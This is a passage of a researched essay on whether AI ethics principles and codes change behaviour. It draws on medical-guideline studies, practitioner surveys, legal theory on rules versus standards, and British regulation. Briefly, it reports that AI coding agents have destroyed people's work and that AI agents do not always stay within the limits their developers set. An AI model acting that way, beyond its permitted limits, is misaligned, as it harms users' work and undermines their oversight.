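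However, students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who did may have followed the news more closely or cared more about ethics to begin with. The question also came after the dilemmas, so a student who had just agreed to write cheating software had some reason not to mention a famous case of it. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, so the finding is based entirely on the students.

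### Does specific guidance work better than vague guidance?

If a broad code has little effect, the natural next step is to try something more detailed, but testing whether the detail helps takes some care. Suppose researchers asked people to produce a design, then gave them a detailed framework for responsible AI and asked for a revision, and the revised designs were rated more responsible than the first ones.

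That would be encouraging, but the detail might not be the cause. People often improve a design on a second attempt. They might also improve it because they had been reminded that responsibility mattered, which a single sentence could have done. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would need other groups that revised their designs with only a broad principle or with no guidance.

An experiment could isolate the effect of detail using the CV-screening tool. Several hundred recruiters would each plan how to use it and then revise the plan. One group would revise with no guidance, a second would first read that hiring should be fair, and a third would receive the employer's two-part fairness policy from the previous section. The difference between the first two groups would measure the principle's effect, and the difference between the last two would measure what the detail adds.

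Medicine has come closer to such a test. Some medical guidelines use phrases like "if clinically appropriate", which leave the doctor to work out what is appropriate. *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, a review of how to write such documents, reports a 1998 study by Richard Grol and colleagues in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations about 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time.

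The gap is large, but the wording may not explain all of it. Guideline writers have a reason to be vague where the evidence is weak or doctors disagree, and doctors might ignore even clear advice on those subjects. It is also harder to judge whether a doctor has followed a vague recommendation.

An experiment by Paul Shekelle and colleagues avoids the first of these problems, because all its guidelines dealt with the same subject. Doctors read descriptions of patients with back pain and decided whether to order electrodiagnostic tests, which measure how well nerves and muscles are working. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, doctors with specific guidelines ordered more tests for patients who needed them, and fewer for patients who didn't, than doctors with non-specific guidelines. So the specific wording helped doctors tell the two kinds of patient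 apart, rather than just making them more or less willing to test. But the patients were imaginary, and the reviewers, writing in 2006, found no other comparison of different ways to formulate recommendations.

Later research has mostly found similar results. In *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?*, therapists were more willing to follow advice that specified what to do, for whom and why than advice that specified only what to do. The same paper describes a randomised trial with 84 users of mental health services. Simple changes that made a schizophrenia guideline easier to understand and act on improved the patients' attitudes to it and their intention to follow it. Like McNamara and colleagues' study, both studies measured what people intended to do.

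According to *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, the psychologists Susan Michie and Marie Johnston (2004) concluded that the most cost-effective way to get guidelines followed was to rewrite them in "behaviorally specific terms". For example, "monitor the tool for bias" could become "the head of recruitment compares the selection rates of men and women on the first Monday of each month and sends the result to the personnel director". Their claim about cost is plausible, since rewriting a document is cheap, but they based it on psychological research about how people carry out plans, not on measurements of what each alternative costs and achieves.

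*A study of guidelines for respiratory tract infections* provides a counter-example from Sweden. It checked national guidelines for general practitioners for features that earlier research, including Grol's, had linked to compliance. The tonsillitis guideline had most of these features, yet doctors seemed to follow it least. The guideline on lower respiratory infections showed the opposite pattern. The researchers concluded that the most important factor was whether a guideline fitted doctors' existing norms. This was a qualitative study of a few guidelines, so it doesn't overturn the experiments, but it suggests a limit on what clear wording can do. A recruiter convinced that the highest-scoring applicants deserve the interviews may resent a precise rule about selection rates as much as a vague one.

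Applying the medical results to AI also takes some caution. A doctor usually decides alone whether to order a test and can do so in a minute. A hiring tool's fairness depends on the people who collected the data, built the model, set the cut-off and read the shortlist, and they often work in different companies. Clear instructions to one of them may achieve little if the others don't cooperate. And if specific wording makes people more likely to follow a guideline, it also makes them more likely to follow a bad one. Doctors can at least check a recommendation against patients' health, but people still disagree about what a fair shortlist is, as the previous section showed.

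### What practitioners report about themselves

Survey results are more encouraging than those of the ACM experiment. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They worked as developers, managers, testers, researchers and in related jobs, and about three quarters had experience developing AI. Of those, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with the principle of data protection and privacy, and 89% with transparency. Asked how often they considered AI ethics principles in their work, 24% answered "always", 45% "often", and 12% "rarely" or "never".

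People who were more familiar with the principles also considered ethics more often. On scales from 1 to 5, each extra point of familiarity was associated with a frequency score about 0.3 points higher. Familiarity with laws and official frameworks, such as the EU AI Act, had a separate association of about 0.24. Years of experience made no detectable difference after the researchers accounted for both kinds of familiarity.

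A survey taken at one time can't show whether reading principles makes people more careful, as a supporter of principles might conclude. People who already care about ethics may read more about it, or people who claim to know the principles may feel obliged to claim to use them. The participants also had no reason to expect anyone to check their answers, and someone can "consider" a principle without changing a decision.

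The answers to more concrete questions were less impressive. Of the managers, 60% said their company had ethics guidelines for developing and deploying AI, and 52% said it regularly audited its systems for compliance with ethics. Nearly two thirds of the developers who answered said their company carried out ethics-related assessments of risk and impact. But when they described these assessments, one mentioned the security team's compliance checks and another wrote only "Peer reviews". Neither is necessarily an assessment of whom a system might harm. An employer could therefore learn very little from a provider's honest yes to the question "Do you assess ethical risks?"

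Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026) similarly note in *Sceptical by design* that 75% of organisations have adopted policies on the use of AI, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. A policy that nobody monitors could still influence people who want to follow it, but the organisation would not know whether it had.

Baldwin and colleagues also found that differences between jobs accounted for over 15% of the variation in how often people considered ethics, but only about 3% of the variation in how familiar they were with the principles. The researchers suggest that the norms of an organisation or a role influence behaviour more than individual knowledge does. If so, a company that wants different behaviour may achieve more by changing people's duties than by reminding them of the principles.

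### Deadlines, metrics and missing owners

Interviews help explain how a company can endorse a principle and then fail to act on it. Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics, many of them current or former employees of technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on the study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes how companies centred on product launches pushed ethics aside. A worker who wanted more time to test a product had to ask colleagues whose success depended on launching on time. Most ethics workers had no authority to insist, so they relied on persuasion and diplomacy.

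Metrics made this harder. Companies set numerical goals and reward staff for reaching them, but it is difficult to put a number on a harm that didn't happen. The same could happen at the employer with the CV tool. If the personnel department has a target for how quickly it fills vacancies, reading 100 rejected CVs at three minutes each adds five hours of work and makes the department look slower, and finding a suitable woman among them doesn't improve the figure.

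Frequent reorganisations also did damage. An ethics worker might spend months getting to know a product team and winning its trust before the company broke up or moved the team. According to Stanford HAI, workers lost relationships they depended on and struggled to access what the organisation had already learned. A company that reorganises keeps its written principles but may lose the knowledge of how to apply them to a particular product.

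For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (2025), Viganò, Hauser and colleagues interviewed 11 people who worked on responsible AI in Swiss organisations or advised them, then held a workshop with 13 participants. Often it was unclear who was responsible for the principles. Responsibility was usually spread across legal departments, IT and digital responsibility teams, and top management showed little interest. The most frequent complaint was about money. Companies often had no separate budget for the work or underestimated how long it would take. One interviewee admitted that a business manager who badly wanted to complete a project might look for ways around the checks.

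Managers in Baldwin and colleagues' survey could name more than one party as responsible for making sure people followed the principles. Sixty-four per cent chose the development team, 64% upper management, 43% an ethics committee and 43% the legal and compliance team. Shared responsibility can work, but it lets each group assume that another is dealing with the problem. Viganò and colleagues also heard that staff weren't sure what words like transparency and trustworthiness meant for their daily work. The multinational group's business units had the same trouble with their charter.

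Some practitioners don't start from principles. *From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025) reports half-hour interviews with 11 people who developed, marketed or sold AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Each person discussed three invented cases from manufacturing, such as an agent that schedules workers' shifts and turns out to disadvantage one group. The researchers built the cases around conflicts between 12 values, including fairness, privacy and transparency, and expected people to weigh these values against one another.

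Most of them rarely argued from morality. Some argued from the customer's wishes, the law and the needs of the business. One of these, a software engineer, asked whether OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, would be to blame if someone used it to plan a robbery. Others focused on technical safeguards and human review. A third group argued from morality, and one product manager said that something can be wrong without being illegal. Most people kept to the same approach from case to case.

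Eleven interviews can't show how common each approach is, but they do suggest one way a principle can go unapplied when two companies are involved. If the CV tool's provider thinks the employer is responsible for the cut-off, and the employer trusts the provider's preset, nobody asks whether the cut-off is fair, even though both companies may have sincerely adopted fairness as a principle.

Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions, and could describe safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said that raising concerns hurt them professionally. Her paper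 calls the result "compliance theatre", in which an organisation produces documents that signal ethical commitment but doesn't consistently act on them.

A company may not see the gap between its principles and its employees' behaviour, CHECKpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reported. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, and the firm Acteon interviewed leaders in ethics, AI and technology about how their staff used generative AI. Cambridge Network's *New research*, a fuller version of the same announcement, reported that some leaders recognised they had no clear way to verify what employees did with AI. Many interviewees said people got little training in thinking critically about AI's outputs, and some thought their organisations cared more about getting staff to adopt AI than about whether they used it responsibly.

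The leaders also described tensions that a set of principles doesn't resolve, such as the one between approving a technology and keeping people accountable for how they use it. For instance, the employer's IT department might approve the CV tool after a security review, and recruiters might then take the approval to mean they could trust its scores.

These studies largely agree, even though they cover different countries and jobs. Their shared weakness is that the researchers mostly talked to people whose job is to promote responsible AI, and such people notice obstacles. A developer who quietly dropped a bad feature after reading the company's principles would probably not appear in the results. None of the studies compared companies that had principles with similar companies that had none, so they explain why principles often fail but don't measure how much good principles do.

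Most of the obstacles also have little to do with broad wording. A team with no budget and a launch on Friday will struggle to follow either a one-line principle or a 60-page framework, and may well find the framework harder. More detail could resolve the complaint about unclear meaning, but the other obstacles call for money, authority and time. Stanford HAI recommends government regulation to give leaders a reason to care about ethics and to protect the people who work on it. The Manchester researchers want regulators to check whether companies follow their safeguards in practice, and companies to reward careful testing. These recommendations are reasonable inferences from what the interviewees described, but the researchers did not test them.

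Deb Donig has tracked the "responsible tech" workforce for four years. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig reports that AI ethicists, algorithmic auditors and similar roles fell from 58% of its jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles concerned with compliance and regulation grew to dominate the field. Donig treats this as the near-disappearance of ethical work, but it could also mean that compliance jobs multiplied while ethics jobs declined more modestly. A compliance officer with a legal deadline may also have more power to delay a product than an ethicist with a set of principles.

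### Principles as instructions to software

Developers increasingly give work to AI coding agents and write instructions for how the agents should behave. Researchers can study these instructions as well as what people report about themselves. *Ethics by Configuration* analysed 40,079 configuration files, which hold standing instructions and settings for the agents, from 8,893 public software projects. The researchers used two language models to find statements that matched one of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, checked the results against human judgments, and then read several hundred of the files themselves.

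About 39% of the files contained at least one such statement. Accountability appeared in 21% of files, transparency in 16%, privacy and security in 15%, and reliability and safety in 14%. Fairness appeared in under 6%, and human, social and environmental wellbeing in 0.6%.

The statements were mostly concrete rules. Under accountability, a file might require the agent to get a person's approval before deleting anything. Under transparency, it might require the agent to report which tests it hadn't run. Some rules were responses to earlier problems. For example, one project blocked a command because it had destroyed people's work several times.

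Part of a principle can be lost when it is turned into instructions, as happened with fairness. The researchers read 93 files with statements about fairness, which the Australian principle defines as including freedom from unfair discrimination. The files contained instructions for agents to make text translatable, support screen readers and explain things to non-expert users, but none dealt with discrimination or bias. A developer can check whether every button has a label that a screen reader can announce, but there is no comparable check for discrimination until somebody chooses a measure, which means taking a side in the disputes described in the previous section.

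Many software projects make no decisions about people, so discrimination may not come up, and we can't conclude that these developers don't care about it. A project that built a CV-screening tool would be a better test. The researchers also point out that a rule can match a principle without coming from it. A programmer who forbids an agent to publish passwords is following ordinary security practice and may never have heard of Australia's principles. So the study doesn't show that principles caused any of the rules. But it does fit the medical evidence that the parts of a principle people follow in everyday work tend to be the ones that can be phrased as definite actions.

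The rules also mostly served the people who wrote them. Fifty-seven per cent of the analysed samples mentioned developers, project maintainers or other contributors, and 20% mentioned the software's end users or society. Of 95 files on accountability, 57 required approval before the agent acted and only 15 called for a person to review its output. Of the 15 files on crediting AI for its work, six included instructions for the agent to remove the credit, which reduces transparency for anyone outside the project.

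The researchers did not test whether agents follow these instructions. Nearly all of them are ordinary prose, and only 1.4% of the ethics-related files were of the kinds that hold settings or scripts, some of which can block an action. The other files rely on the agent to comply, much as a company's principles rely on its employees.

### What does a voluntary promise constrain?

Google's AI principles are a good test of whether a company's public promise limits what it does. The company published them in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Most of the text was broad, but it listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.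 In February 2025 Google issued a new version without the list.

In the new text, the company still promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the revision in a post on the company's blog. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. Someone could accept this argument without being cynical about ethics. But the revision also shows that the company that made the promise could decide when circumstances had changed enough to withdraw it.

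The old list does seem to have cost Google potential revenue while it was in force. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor. At the end of 2022, with the list still in force, Google won a share of the replacement contract. Cloud computing isn't a weapon, so this was compatible with the list's wording, though some of the employees who protested in 2018 had probably hoped the list would rule out more.

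A company has a selfish reason to keep a promise if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose an employer promises that its hiring will be fair, and keeping the promise takes £30,000 a year in extra interviews and reviews. If outsiders proved it had broken the promise, it would lose £400,000 through bad publicity and withdrawn applications. But "fair" is so vague that they have only a 5% chance of proving it. The expected cost of breaking the promise is therefore £20,000, so an employer that cared only about money would break it. If the employer had instead promised to publish each group's selection rate every year, and this raised the chance of exposure to 25%, the expected cost would be £100,000 and keeping the promise would save money.

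On this reasoning, specific wording can make even a voluntary promise more effective, because outsiders can see when a company breaks or withdraws it. Google's pledge on weapons was specific enough that journalists could report in 2025 that the company had dropped it. Few people would have noticed if Google had only replaced "socially beneficial" with a similar phrase. But a company can also delete a promise before breaking it, and then it faces only the embarrassment of the deletion, which Google evidently found acceptable. A contract or a law prevents this, since one party normally can't rewrite it alone.

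### Ethics washing

Critics attribute such flexible promises to *ethics washing*, in which companies use the language of ethics to look responsible but make decisions as before. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) describes this as treating ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". In the critics' view, product plans, release dates and partnerships determine what a company does, and its principles are public relations. Some critics add that companies publish principles to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. If that worked, the principles would do harm by preventing regulation, even if nobody inside the company read them.

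Wilfley and colleagues examined OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website used the word "ethics" or a variant of it, including one that used it in the title of a new compliance officer's previous job. In 2024 alone, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times. The researchers interpret this as a narrowing of the subject, with the language of safety and risk displacing questions about justice and power.

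The word counts are consistent with ethics washing, but they are poor evidence of it. A company that hardly mentions ethics can't be using the word as a disguise. It could be using "safety" that way, but showing this would require evidence that its safety work was hollow, which word counts don't provide. The interviews with ethics workers are better evidence, because the workers describe what happened when a principle conflicted with a launch date. But even the interviews don't establish a motive, because a company that published principles to deceive would look much the same to an outsider as one that meant them sincerely but failed to budget for them.

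Defenders of principles can reply that the motive matters less than critics suppose, because a company that publishes a principle to improve its image still gives employees and customers a standard to quote against it. McNamara and colleagues, despite their own negative result, say that one of the recognised benefits of a code is that it gives employees a reason to refuse to do something unethical. An engineer who can tell a manager "this breaks our published policy" is in a stronger position than one who can only say "I don't like this". In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warns that some critics have become so suspicious of corporate ethics that they dismiss ethical reasoning altogether, although they need it to explain what the companies are doing wrong.

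The reply is strongest where the engineer can speak up safely and the policy is specific enough to quote. The Manchester interviews suggest that engineers often can't speak up safely, and "be fair" isn't specific enough. The dispute is also hard to settle because neither critics nor defenders know how often principles lead a company to drop a product. Companies seldom announce such decisions, though the public may eventually find out about products launched in spite of a company's principles.

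## When is broad wording better than a detailed rule?

Lawmakers often write broadly on purpose, even when they intend to punish violations and even though a company can evade a vague promise more easily than a specific one. Legal theorists have studied this choice for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and they distinguish *rules* from *open-ended standards*. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. With an open-ended standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", a court or official works out the content case by case. A principle such as fairness becomes an open-ended standard when a legislature makes it binding.

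Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, illustrates the choice with a disagreement between two US Supreme Court justices about drivers at railway crossings. In 1927 Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who couldn't be sure whether a train was coming had to stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In 1934 Benjamin Cardozo objected that a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to the car, and that getting out might be dangerous. He wanted juries to decide whether a driver had taken reasonable care. Holmes's rule was more predictable, but Cardozo's open-ended standard was fairer to a sensible driver at an unusual crossing.

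### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

The Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated the choice as a matter of cost. For Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, the difference between the two is when somebody works out what the law requires. With a rule, lawmakers do this once, in advance. With an open-ended standard, each company does it with its own lawyers, and a court may do it again after something has gone wrong. A rule therefore costs more to write and less to apply, so it pays for itself only if enough similar cases arise:

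break-even number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving each time someone applies it

Suppose a government wants to regulate CV-screening tools, and each employer that adopts one counts as a deployment. (All figures are invented.) A detailed rule that fixes the tests, the sample sizes and the largest acceptable gap between groups costs £2,000,000 to write, and each employer then spends £500 checking that it complies. An open-ended standard, "take reasonable care that the tool is fair", costs £200,000 to write, but each employer spends £3,000 on legal and technical advice. The rule costs £1,800,000 more to write and saves £2,500 per deployment, so it becomes cheaper overall after 1,800,000 ÷ 2,500 = 720 deployments.

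This assumes the rule leads to equally good decisions. It may not, because some employers will run pointless tests on a harmless tool and others will keep a bad tool that happens to pass. If these mistakes cost an average of £1,500 per deployment, the saving shrinks to £1,000 and the rule saves money overall only after 1,800 deployments.

Technical change can make the detailed rule much less attractive. Suppose employers deploy 300 tools a year for ten years, and the tools change so much that the government has to write a new rule every two years, paying the full cost each time.

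| Over ten years and 3,000 deployments | Writing | Applying | Poor fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended standard | £0.2m | £9.0m | none | £9.2m |
| Rule that lasts ten years | £2.0m | £1.5m | none | £3.5m |
| Rule that lasts ten years but fits worse | £2.0m | £1.5m | £4.5m | £8.0m |
| Rule rewritten every two years | £10.0m | £1.5m | none | £11.5m |

A detailed rule that lasts is by far the cheapest option, and even one that fits badly costs less than the open-ended standard. But if officials have to write five versions, the rule would need 3,920 deployments to pay for itself, and there are only 3,000. The rule would again be cheaper if each new version cost less than about £1.4 million because officials could keep most of the old text.

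Rewriting a detailed rule also takes time. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an American AI agency would usually have to publish its proposed rules and invite comments before adopting them. It adds that AI methods would plausibly advance faster than this process, and concludes that the agency would have to review its rules often. In Kaplow's terms, that is a reason to regulate the fastest-changing parts of AI with broad wording, because frequent review makes a detailed rule expensive.

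The £3,000 cost of applying the open-ended standard might fall, however. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), an encyclopedia entry on the same theory, also covers how precedents change the law. Once a court has accepted a certain test as reasonable care, later employers can copy it. If the first 500 employers paid £3,000 each and the other 2,500 paid £1,000, the ten-year total would fall from £9.2 million to £4.2 million. By then the open-ended standard would be close to a rule, written by judges rather than officials. But a precedent about the tools of 2026 may be little help with those of 2028, so fast technical change raises the cost of open-ended standards as well.

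The total cost also doesn't show who pays it. The government pays most of the cost of writing a detailed rule, but employers pay most of the cost of interpreting broad wording. An expense of £3,000 would be trivial for a bank but might matter to a shop with six employees. A government that is short of money could therefore choose broad wording even when it costs the country more.

### Rules that apply to the wrong cases

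Lawyers call a rule *over-inclusive* if it forbids harmless conduct and *under-inclusive* if it permits conduct it was meant to prevent. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* discusses an American rule that stopped airline pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. The rule was easy to apply, but it grounded healthy pilots of 61 and did nothing about unfit pilots of 55. An open-ended standard could instead ground any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This would fit the purpose better, but pilots and officials could argue about every case. A third option is a formula that combines a pilot's medical results and experience. It would be more accurate than an age limit and leave less to argue about than the open-ended standard, but it would take a lot of work to write and use.

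When a rule produces silly results, the remedy may be a more detailed rule rather than a broader one. Kaplow separates when lawmakers settle the content of a law from how simple the law is. A complicated rule can fit its purpose closely, while a jury can apply an open-ended standard crudely, for example by asking only whether the driver stopped.

The employer's fairness policy has both kinds of error. The share of qualified men the tool finds must be within five percentage points of the share of qualified women it finds. A tool that finds only 20% of the qualified people in each group would comply. But a good tool tested on 20 qualified men and 20 qualified women might find 16 of the men and 14 of the women. It would fail because the gap is ten points, although a difference of two people could easily be chance. The employer could add a minimum accuracy and a minimum sample size. Each addition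 would fix a known problem but give providers another threshold to design around.

### Why principles can be more predictable

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that principles give more certainty than rules in complex, changing fields with large economic interests. He thinks rules give more certainty when the activity is simple and stable and little money is at stake. This limits the usual argument for rules, which is that people can predict how officials will apply them.

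He argues that when rich companies face a long rulebook, their advisers look for gaps between the rules, or for one rule that seems to permit what another forbids. The government closes each gap with another rule, and the advisers look for ways around that one too. As the rules multiply, it becomes harder to predict which of them a court will apply to a new scheme. A plain principle against avoiding tax gives advisers less to exploit.

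Providers of hiring software could avoid a detailed rule in a similar way. Suppose a rule requires human review whenever a tool "rejects" an applicant. A provider could redesign its tool to rank all 1,000 applicants, and recruiters with time for 150 interviews would invite the top 150. The tool would have rejected nobody, yet 850 people would have lost their chance without anyone reading their CVs. A requirement that "nobody should lose a job opportunity because of software without a fair chance of human review" would cover both designs, though people could still dispute what a fair chance is.

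Braithwaite still sees a use for rules. His *Making tax law more certain* proposes that the legislature make a few overarching principles binding, then write sets of rules for the most common transactions, which serve only as examples of how the principles apply. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle takes precedence. Under a hiring law of this kind, the five-point limit would illustrate fairness, so a provider couldn't defend the dreadful tool by showing that it had met the limit.

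Under this arrangement, an honest employer that followed the published example exactly could still learn later that it had broken the law. Braithwaite's answer is that judges, officials and practitioners need to keep discussing the principles until they share a sense of what these require. Tax lawyers have had generations to develop such a sense, much longer than the people who build, buy and regulate hiring tools, and Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine suggests that the latter group will find it harder.

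Some evidence for Braithwaite's view comes from outside tax. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) examines the inspection of Australian nursing homes. In 1987 the government had introduced 31 broad requirements, including that staff respect residents' dignity and that the home have a "homelike environment". Critics called them motherhood statements. The researchers shared these doubts at first, and admitted that the requirements had embarrassed them in front of American regulators, who had far more detailed ones.

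To test whether inspectors could apply such language consistently, an experienced nurse inspected each of 50 homes at the same time as a government team of two or three people. The nurse and the team weren't allowed to discuss the requirements during the visit. Each side rated every requirement as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The correlation between the two sides' total scores for the homes was 0.93 before they compared notes and 0.96 after. They gave the same rating for the homelike environment in 88% of homes before conferring and 94% after.

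Inspectors found that fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 requirements, so their high agreement wasn't just a result of nearly every home passing everything. Braithwaite and Braithwaite conclude that the Australian ratings were much more reliable than American ones, partly because of the broad wording. A plausible explanation is that an inspector with a very long list can't give every item proper attention, and two inspectors will neglect different items.

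The study has limits that matter for AI. It compared inspectors who worked in the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states. Consistent ratings can also be wrong, as in their example of a 13-inch ruler marked as 12 inches, which gives the same wrong measurement every time. A government team spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, where it could see how staff treated residents, but an inspector who spent a day watching recruiters use a CV tool would learn almost nothing about how it treats qualified women, because that shows up only in data on many applicants. The inspector would need a test, which somebody would have to specify.

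### Principles in financial regulation

British financial regulation is a larger and less successful example. The Financial Services Authority, which supervised the country's banks and insurers from 2001 to 2013, had a long rulebook but also eleven binding principles, including that a firm must act with integrity and treat its customers fairly. In 2007 it announced that it would rely more on the principles. The legal scholar Julia Black of the London School of Economics became the best-known analyst of this approach.

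*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes several ways this kind of regulation can undermine itself. Principles leave firms free to choose their own methods, but nervous firms may all copy whatever method looks safest. A regulator has to punish some breaches or nobody will take the principles seriously, but if it punishes honest misreadings, firms will demand guidance so detailed that it becomes another rulebook. Principles can also build trust between a regulator and the firms it supervises, but they only work if some of that trust already exists.

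The financial crisis destroyed much of it. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and the government nationalised it five months later. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

The evidence that broad wording helped cause the crisis is weak. The crisis began in the United States, where financial regulation relied more on detailed rules. The international rules on how much capital banks must hold were also long and technical, and banks had found ways to satisfy them while taking large risks. In its own review of Northern Rock, the FSA blamed poor supervision, including too few staff and too little checking of their work. A regulator that hardly looks at a bank will miss breaches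 of broad principles and may also miss breaches of detailed rules.

The principles later proved useful in a scandal over payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover borrowers' repayments if they fell ill or lost their jobs. Banks had sold it to many people who could never have claimed on it. When the FSA told them to reconsider old complaints, the banks went to court and argued that the regulator couldn't use broad principles to demand more than its detailed sales rules had required. In 2011 the High Court rejected this argument. Banks eventually paid customers about £38 billion in compensation. Braithwaite would have wanted the ruling, because it meant a principle still bound firms that had complied with the rules, but it came years after most of the sales.

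Black's analysis and the FSA's record suggest that a binding principle needs a regulator with the staff to investigate and the confidence to punish. Broad wording takes less work to draft, but it doesn't reduce the work of supervision and may well increase it.

### The case for AI principles

Most AI principles have neither courts nor a regulator behind them, so their defenders need other arguments. The AI governance researcher Elizabeth Seger offered two in 2022. The first is that principles are a starting point. "Do no harm" doesn't settle whether a doctor should help a dying patient end their life, but it raises the question, and a profession that debates it can end up with a policy. Seger accepts that this takes a lot of work, because somebody has to define the principle, find the situations where it matters, write guidance for each and arrange enforcement, and people can dispute every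 step.

The objection to broad principles is that a company may publish a list and feel it has finished, particularly if the next step would start an argument between its engineers and its lawyers. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, two early critics of the four principles of medical ethics, thought such principles were at best checklists of issues worth remembering. Even a checklist has some value to an employer that would otherwise have forgotten to consider applicants with disabilities.

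Seger also argues that principles shape the culture of a profession, even if nobody turns them into rules. Doctors once tended to assume that they knew best. After respect for patients' autonomy became a central principle of medical ethics, a doctor who ignored it risked the disapproval of colleagues. Seger thinks AI principles could do the same in an industry that prizes speed, efficiency and scale. This would also help with detailed rules, because no set of rules covers every decision, and people put more effort into rules they believe in. For example, a doctor who doesn't care about autonomy may collect the signature on a consent form without making sure the patient understands the operation.

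It is hard to know how much of the change in medicine came from the principles, because courts were developing the law of informed consent and hospitals were setting up ethics committees in the same decades. The experiment with the ACM code also gives little support to the cultural argument, since developers who read the code made much the same choices as those who didn't. A defender could fairly reply that culture changes over years and that a half-hour questionnaire can't detect this, but the argument is then still largely untested for AI. Seger doesn't claim that principles are enough on their own, and recommends combining them with regulation.

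In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complains that AI companies and legislators produce long documents that few people read. He wants a short list of minimum moral rules that all nations developing AI would accept, such as that humanity keeps ultimate authority over AI, and that AI must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. He argues that the biblical commandments worked partly because everyone could see at once when somebody had broken one. Violations are harder to notice when a prohibition is buried in a long document, and lawyers have more wording to dispute.

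Reif concedes that ten sentences can't replace technical work or regulation, just as the commandments didn't replace centuries of Jewish case law. He also acknowledges that developers already train most of his principles into their models, and that recent events have shown that AI agents don't always stay within the limits their developers set. He thinks the missing piece is public agreement on what AI must never do.

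A sentence that is easy to remember can still be hard to apply. "Do not deceive" clearly prohibits a chatbot from telling applicants that a person has read their CVs when nobody has. "Do not cause harm" is much less clear. A CV tool that rejects a suitable applicant harms that person, and so does a recruiter who makes the same mistake, yet nobody wants to forbid recruitment. Reif says that ten people asked what an AI agent may do would give ten confused answers. They might disagree as much about what counts as "harm". His argument works best for prohibitions that are short and definite, and few of the ten headlines in the Dumfries House Principles are both.

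A public pledge also gives critics a standard by which to judge a company. In the United States it can have legal consequences too, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2014 the messaging company Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear, when recipients had several ways to keep them. No law had required Snapchat to make messages disappear, but the FTC could hold the company to its promise.

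A vague pledge is much harder to enforce in court. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had praised its own integrity and compliance while it was breaking Medicare rules. An American appeals court ruled against them. It found some statements from the company's code of ethics too general for any reasonable investor to rely on, and called them a textbook example of "puffery", the legal term for empty boasting. An employer that promises "we are committed to fair AI" has probably said nothing that a court would enforce. Judging companies by their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, since a company that promises nothing definite can't be shown to have broken a promise.

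### Britain's five principles

In March 2023 the British government decided to regulate AI mainly through principles. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five of them in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

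The government's reasons were close to Kaplow's and Braithwaite's. It feared that detailed legislation would soon be out of date, and it thought that medical and financial regulators would understand the risks in their own fields better than a new AI agency would. (The EU had also begun with broad ethics guidelines but was by then turning them into a statute.) The principles had no legal force of their own. The government expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to them later, but in February 2024 it chose to keep them voluntary for the time being. It asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April and offered £10 million to help them develop expertise.

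The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had twice proposed a law to write the five principles into statute, but neither attempt had government support. Nearly three years after the white paper, the principles were still guidance that regulators applied through older laws.

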